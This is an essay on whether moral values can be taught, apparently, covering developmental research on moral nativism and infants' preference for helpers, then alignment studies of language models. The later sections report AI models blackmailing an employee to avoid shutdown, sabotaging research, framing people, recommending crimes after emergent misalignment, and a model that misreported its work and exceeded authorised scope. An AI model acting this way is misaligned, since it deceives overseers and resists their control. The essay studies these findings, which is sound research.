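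Mikhail argues that nobody teaches children this distinction. Parents tell a child not to hit her brother, but they rarely discuss means and side effects. Even so, young children consider whether someone did harm on purpose. Mikhail concludes that the principles are inborn, using the same poverty-of-the-stimulus argument that nativists make about grammar.

This shows that moral judgements have more structure than people can put into words. It is weaker evidence that the structure is inborn. People who volunteer for moral puzzles on a website are not typical of humanity. People also learn many things without having them explained, such as how close to stand to a stranger. Nativists would have to show that children's experience contains too little information for them to learn the distinction, which is hard without a record of what children see and hear.

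### Prinz's answer

The philosopher Jesse Prinz agrees that morality has inborn ingredients, but denies that any of them is specifically moral. He points to societies that have approved of headhunting, infanticide or killing for public entertainment. Nearly every society has some rule against harming its own members, but these rules differ greatly in whom they protect and when. A society with no such rule would not last long, so people everywhere could have arrived at one without being born with it.

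In Prinz's account, children learn morality through ordinary emotions. For example, a boy hits his sister, and their father becomes angry or withdraws affection. The boy is upset, and after enough of these episodes he feels bad at the thought of hitting her. Prinz thinks guilt is largely sadness that has become attached to one's own bad behaviour.

Nativists often reply that very young children distinguish morality from convention. Children say that hitting is wrong even if the teacher allows it, but that wearing pyjamas to school is all right if the teacher says so. Prinz answers that adults teach the difference without intending to, because they respond differently to the two kinds of offence. After a child hits someone, adults are likely to point out that the victim is crying.

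The variety of moral rules doesn't refute Mikhail, who can reply that a moral grammar allows for different moralities, just as an inborn language faculty allows for different languages. Prinz's account of learning is a stronger objection, because if it is right, there is no need for a moral grammar. But Prinz assumes that children mind losing a parent's affection, and many children also seem upset when someone else cries. He therefore rejects inborn moral principles but keeps feelings that make moral teaching possible.

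### Helpers and hinderers

Infants could help settle the dispute, because nobody has had much chance to teach them morals. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden shape with large eyes trying to climb a hill. After it failed twice, either a second shape pushed it up from behind or a third shape pushed it back down on its third attempt. The infants watched both events repeatedly until they paid less attention. An experimenter then offered them the helper and the hinderer and noted which one they reached for.

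All 12 of the six-month-olds chose the helper, as did 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds. If infants were choosing at random, all 12 would choose the helper about once in 4,000 experiments. The preference disappeared when the climber had no eyes and never moved by itself, so the infants did not just like whatever pushed things upwards. In another experiment, seven out of eight infants at each age preferred a helper to a neutral shape, and seven out of eight preferred a neutral shape to a hinderer.

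Other researchers noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top of the hill. When they had it bounce at the bottom instead, infants tended to choose the hinderer, as if they liked whichever shape came with the bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, compared the effects of bouncing and a social cue, whether the climber looked towards the top. She concluded that the infants' choices depended on the climber's gaze, because it showed them what the climber was trying to do.

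That answered the objection but didn't show whether other laboratories would get the same result. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), who had detailed advice from Hamlin, showed animated videos to 32 infants aged 14 to 16 months. Sixteen chose the helper, the number expected by chance.

A much larger test came from ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant experiment together. Lucca and colleagues (2025), in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, tested 1,018 infants aged between five and a half and ten and a half months, in 37 laboratories on five continents. Hamlin was a co-author. After exclusions, 567 infants gave usable results. Of those who saw a climber helped and hindered, 49.3 per cent chose the helper. Of those who saw the same pushes applied to a lifeless object, 55.9 per cent chose the shape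 that had pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50 per cent.

The 2007 figure, for both ages together, was 93 per cent. Roughly 300 infants saw the climber, so chance could have moved their result by about six percentage points in either direction. Even a real preference of 60 per cent would be hard to reconcile with the result. The researchers had to exclude nearly half of the infants they tested, but it isn't obvious why this would hide a strong preference. They concluded that the preference in the hill scene is weaker than people had thought, develops later, or does not exist.

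Infants may still respond to helping in other scenes. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, July 2026) reports a study run over video calls to families' homes. A puppet bear dropped its ball, and one rabbit always gave it back while another always ran off with it. When both rabbits then appeared on the screen, infants looked at the helpful one for an average of 10.1 seconds and at the other for 6.6, and 22 out of 24 looked longer at the helper. Woo and colleagues also say that pooling all the studies, including the failures, still shows an overall preference for helpers.

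But the preference was fragile. In the next experiment, one rabbit behaved the same way four times and then did the opposite once. Only 27 of 48 infants looked longer at the more helpful rabbit, and they showed no clear sign of noticing the change. When the opposite action came first, the preference disappeared.

So infants probably do favour helpers in some circumstances, though the original experiment is no longer good evidence for it. This preference doesn't show that morality is inborn, since a child who likes kind people may not be kind. An infant might look at the helpful rabbit because helpful companions are useful, without thinking that the rabbit did right. It might also have learned to like helpers, since by eleven months it has spent most of its waking life with people who hand things back to it.

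### What would put a child's education out of an AI's reach

If Mikhail is right that children have too little evidence to learn moral principles, a machine that started without those principles could not learn them from a child's experience either. This is the best support any of these theories gives to the claim that an AI cannot learn morality as a child does. But a machine could have many more examples than a child has, or it could be given the principles, which Mikhail has tried to state precisely enough for a computer to apply. His theory is also about how people judge actions, not how they behave. Frank may know that it is wrong to push the man and push him anyway, so a machine with a perfect moral grammar could still be unkind.

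The kind of mind Tooby and Cosmides describe would also support the claim that an AI cannot be raised to be good, if children became kind through dozens of separate mechanisms, each responding to its own cue. The sibling research shows what one such mechanism might be like, but nobody has shown that ordinary kindness to strangers needs dozens of them.

Prinz rejects inborn morality, but his theory fits Yudkowsky's argument as well as the behaviourist's does, because the boy who hits his sister learns his lesson only if his father's anger upsets him. Heyes's starter kit and Buller's learning biases lead to much the same conclusion. These theories imply that a machine needs a few built-in social motives before it is taught, but they give no reason to think that a machine with those motives could not learn morality as a child does.

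## Language models as a test of teaching values through human culture

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if engineers use anything like today's methods to build an AI far more capable than people, it will kill everyone. The book's online supplement has a short entry, *Can’t we just train it to act like a human*, on whether we could raise an AI like a child, and the answer begins "Brains aren't blank slates."

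People still propose raising AI to be good. The computer scientist De Kai, a pioneer of online translation, argues in his book *Raising AI* that AI copies the public as children copy their parents, so everyone who uses it is a parent. A review, *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, objects that parents control a child's early surroundings and shape its values, while users can do neither. The reviewer thinks the engineers who train a model are more like its parents, and compares the scientists who invent learning algorithms to evolution, because they determine what kinds of mind are possible. Yudkowsky complained in 2008 that people think about the role of parents and forget the role of evolution.

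Most of the supplement's answer repeats his argument from that time. It also reuses the Soviet example, now called New Soviet Man, although the evidence on Soviet upbringing is more mixed than the entry suggests.

In 2001 Yudkowsky wanted readers to picture an AI as a blank slate, but according to the later supplement, AIs don't start out as blank slates either, and modern methods will give them values unlike ours. Its example is ChatGPT, which seems to have led some mentally unwell people deeper into psychosis. That shows training can leave a model with harmful habits, but not that the habits are alien, since people also encourage one another's delusions.

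The most important claim, made in a footnote, is that although developers train language models to imitate people, the models don't thereby acquire human traits: "An AI that imitates a drunk person doesn't thereby become drunk." The comparison works because drunkenness requires alcohol in the blood, which imitation can't supply. But a student who imitates a teacher doing long division, and then gets new problems right, is doing long division. Kindness seems to be somewhere in between. If it includes feeling something when others suffer, a program could imitate it perfectly and still lack it. For safety, though, the AI's actions matter most, so we need to know whether it would still act kindly in situations unlike its training examples, and when unkindness would achieve more.

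### How a language model acquires its behaviour

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, which start out random. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a program has the network predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in human text, then adjusts the numbers to make the actual token more likely. It repeats this over a large part of what people have put online. To predict the next line of a quarrel or a letter of condolence, the network has to capture something about how people behave. After pretraining, it can continue almost any text in almost any character's voice. Developers then train it to answer as a helpful assistant. In fine-tuning, they continue the same adjustments on chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, people or programs score them, and the adjustments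 make high-scoring answers more likely.

A language model is very different from a program that somebody writes by hand. The young AI that Yudkowsky imagined in 2001 had to work out from nothing why anyone would punch it in the nose, whereas a language model's training text contains many accounts of people being punched and what they did next. He was right to warn against expecting human reactions from AIs in general, but there is more reason to expect them from a network that has learned from human writing.

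A language model is also very different from a child. A child starts with likes and dislikes and, on Prinz's account, learns morality because a parent's anger upsets it. A model starts with what people wrote after they had felt such things, so it learns their responses but, as far as anyone knows, doesn't have whatever made them respond that way.

A model can be taught because a training procedure adjusts its numbers, and that procedure works the same way whether the text is about gearboxes or forgiveness. So teaching does depend on something engineers built, as Yudkowsky said, but they didn't have to build anything specific to morality to change a model's behaviour. It is much harder to predict how the behaviour will change.

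### Bad advice about cars

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on thousands of programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, and even argued for enslaving humans. They called this emergent misalignment. (An AI is misaligned if it acts against what its developers or users intend.)

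In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got the same result by training a model on bad advice. They had GPT-4o produce 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer, then tested them on 44 questions that might bring out bad behaviour. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The copies trained on correct advice did not change in this way.

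Wrong advice about cars contains nothing about robbing banks, so the model must already have been able to produce that answer, just as an animal that grows fur in the cold already has the genes for it. Wang and colleagues looked for the source of this ability with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many patterns, some of which match a recognisable subject. Of about two million patterns, the one with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned copies made such answers less common.

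They think that during pretraining a model learns to write many characters, including villains. Because villains give bad advice, fine-tuning on bad advice makes the model more likely to write as a villain, and so to show the villain's other behaviour. The effect is easy to reverse. Training on about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misaligned answers from a model that had learned insecure code, and correct health advice worked almost as well.

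Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the experiment on four smaller models. After training on harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers 17 to 35 per cent of the time, compared with under 0.5 per cent after good advice. The researchers then searched a million web pages for text that activated the patterns responsible and found many stories of villains and domination.

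Training on these pages had surprisingly little effect. Even when the researchers presented them as answers to questions, the misalignment rate stayed below 5 per cent, and many of the models' answers became incoherent. When another AI wrote new questions and answers from the same pages, the rate reached about 10 per cent. Vetter and colleagues can't yet say whether the format or the AI's phrasing made the difference. They suggest that fine-tuning may give the assistant role a character the model already knows, rather than create a new one. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that narrow fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart.

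These results are encouraging because training in one subject changes conduct in others, so the models seem to have picked up a general distinction between good and bad behaviour that nobody programmed. The results also weaken Yudkowsky's argument that an AI would hate its makers only if programmers wrote the code for this "line by line", because nobody wrote code to make the models recommend bank robbery. But a person who spent a month learning to repair cars badly would probably not start recommending bank robbery. The models have learned how both kind and cruel people behave, and a few thousand examples are enough to switch them from one to the other.

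### What the training text says about AI

A model that learns from human culture also learns what people expect of AIs, and much of that comes from science fiction. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four small models, each pretrained on about 500 billion tokens, that differed only in what their training text said about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The researchers added AI-written documents, about 1 per cent of the total, to the training text of the other two. These documents showed AIs in high-stakes situations, behaving well in one model's text and badly in the other's.

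The test consisted of 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions. In one of these situations, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before any training as an assistant. The added documents covered situations from the first group of questions but not the second.

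| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed would score 50 per cent, so the rise from 45 to 51 per cent is weak evidence that stories about bad AIs make a model worse, especially as the textbook questions show no rise. The effect of the good examples is far too large to dismiss. It carried over to situations the documents had not covered and lasted through further training. After both models had that training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text.

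But the questions measure what a model predicts an AI assistant would do. Someone who has read thousands of stories about loyal butlers can predict that the next butler will be loyal, even if the reader is not loyal to anyone. Tice and colleagues also found that the good examples did not protect models from emergent misalignment. The models were far smaller than commercial ones, and choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting independently over a long task.

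### Teaching principles and reasons

Anthropic has written a constitution for its Claude models that describes at length the character and values it wants them to have. When it introduced the constitution, Anthropic said that explaining the reasons behind its wishes made training more likely to cultivate good values. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports the company's tests of this approach.

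In one test, a model working through a fictional company's email learned that an employee was about to shut the model down and that he was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Two similar tests gave the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Across the three tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time.

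The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting the temptation to misbehave in similar situations. Although these examples closely resembled the tests, the rate fell only to 15 per cent. They then produced new examples in which the AI also discussed its ethical reasons for acting well, and the rate fell to about 3 per cent. With nearly three times as much of this material, the rate fell to about 1 per cent.

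A set of examples with 3 million tokens worked as well as one with 85 million. In the smaller set, a user described a difficult ethical choice and the AI gave thoughtful advice, but faced no temptation itself. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19 per cent. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

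The advice experiment is the strongest evidence among these that a model can learn something more general than the behaviour in its examples. It also fits Goertzel and Pitt's recommendation that teachers give reasons along with rewards. But the model may have learned to imitate a more consistent character. Misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models answered "what do you think" differently from questions about what Claude believed. Kutasov and colleagues take this to mean that the model is not fully attached to the character.

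Armstrong's worry about changed surroundings was also justified. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations resembling the tests, almost never used blackmail, but it misbehaved in less familiar situations more often than later models did. Anthropic was testing its own products, and the researchers say they can't rule out harmful actions that their tests don't detect.

### Two ways to read the results

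One reading is that a general learner can acquire people's values from human text, because the text carries enough of what evolved minds produce. Our drives have left traces in what we praise, regret and forgive, and in the reasons we give. A model that learned the pattern behind these traces might not need the drives themselves. If so, an AI should apply moral lessons to new situations, learn more from explanations than from examples alone, and keep behaving well even when it could gain by behaving badly.

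The other reading is that a model learns from text only how to play people convincingly. It would then behave well wherever the text or its training suggests a good character, but a small change in the training could bring out a different one. It would also gradually stop behaving well if further training rewarded something else.

The advice experiment favours the first reading, and the fact that bad car advice so easily produces a villain favours the second. Neither result is decisive. A good enough imitator would also carry a lesson over to new situations, because a convincing character behaves consistently. People with real values also act differently in different roles, though few change as completely as these models did. The readings differ most clearly on what would happen if a very capable AI were strongly rewarded for departing from the good conduct it had learned. The experiments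 provide little evidence about this. Tice and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning. Anthropic's improvements persisted through it, but that training was itself meant to make the model less harmful.

### Byrnes on inborn social drives

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain produces motives, thinks good behaviour will not survive that kind of pressure. He believes the brain learns by reinforcement, and that inborn drives, including hunger, pain and a drive to be liked and admired, determine what it finds rewarding. A prisoner who keeps a secret under torture may be giving up relief from pain because he cares how others will see him. Byrnes calls the reward people get from approval "Approval Reward", and suggests that some sociopaths may lack it.

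This is more than minimal nativism, because the drives are specifically social. But it requires much less than the thousands of inborn concepts that Tooby and Cosmides propose, and is closer to Heyes's starter kit. Most of what a person knows about right and wrong could still come from learning.

Byrnes accepts that language models already behave somewhat as if they cared about approval. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he says they do this because they imitate people who do care. He writes that this behaviour gives many people hope, while pessimists answer that it is fake or brittle and will break down as models become more powerful. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that it is easy to get helpful and honest behaviour from today's models because they imitate people. He expects later AIs to learn mainly by reinforcement, with no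 human examples to imitate, and to treat people as a resource to manipulate and exploit.

If he is right, today's models are weak evidence about the systems that worry him. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), an imaginary optimist objects that he has no evidence about such systems, and he replies that there is no evidence either way. That is a fair answer to someone who treats current models as proof of safety, but it means his own prediction rests on theory. A reader commenting on the essay pointed out that developers already use more and more reinforcement learning on language models. An optimist might expect a system built this way to keep humanlike goals because it started by imitating humans.

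Byrnes agrees that imitation has given language models some of the same behaviour as people without the drives, so his account of people also doesn't settle what machines will do. His case depends on whether imitation keeps having this effect as training changes.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers how to build such drives into a machine. He imagines researchers who already have a powerful, brain-like AI that is indifferent to human welfare, and who want to know what code to write for its rewards. He presents this as a question he is still working on.

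### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests it did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

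According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had also become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was hard to get an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope.

We would expect roughly this on Byrnes's view if OpenAI had rewarded the model too strongly for finishing tasks. But OpenAI had not established the cause when it announced the decision, and the result also fits the other reading. An honest employee may start cutting corners in a job that pays only for finished work, and we wouldn't conclude that their earlier honesty was fake.

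Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says OpenAI will look for the cause, keep the same base model for future versions of GPT-6, and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. Keeping the base model suggests that OpenAI doesn't think what the model learned from human text is beyond repair. But the experience with Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that if OpenAI rewards honesty only in situations like those it tests, the next model could pass the tests and still be dishonest elsewhere.

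Perhaps an AI doesn't need human values. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* takes seriously Yudkowsky and Soares's concern that strange drives could lead a powerful AI to catastrophe, but treats it as less worrying than they do, particularly for AIs of intermediate ability. The main reason is that we don't have to build AIs that pursue their own long-term goals as hard as they can. A good imitation of kindness might be enough in a system that does limited tasks and stops where its users want. However, GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within those limits.
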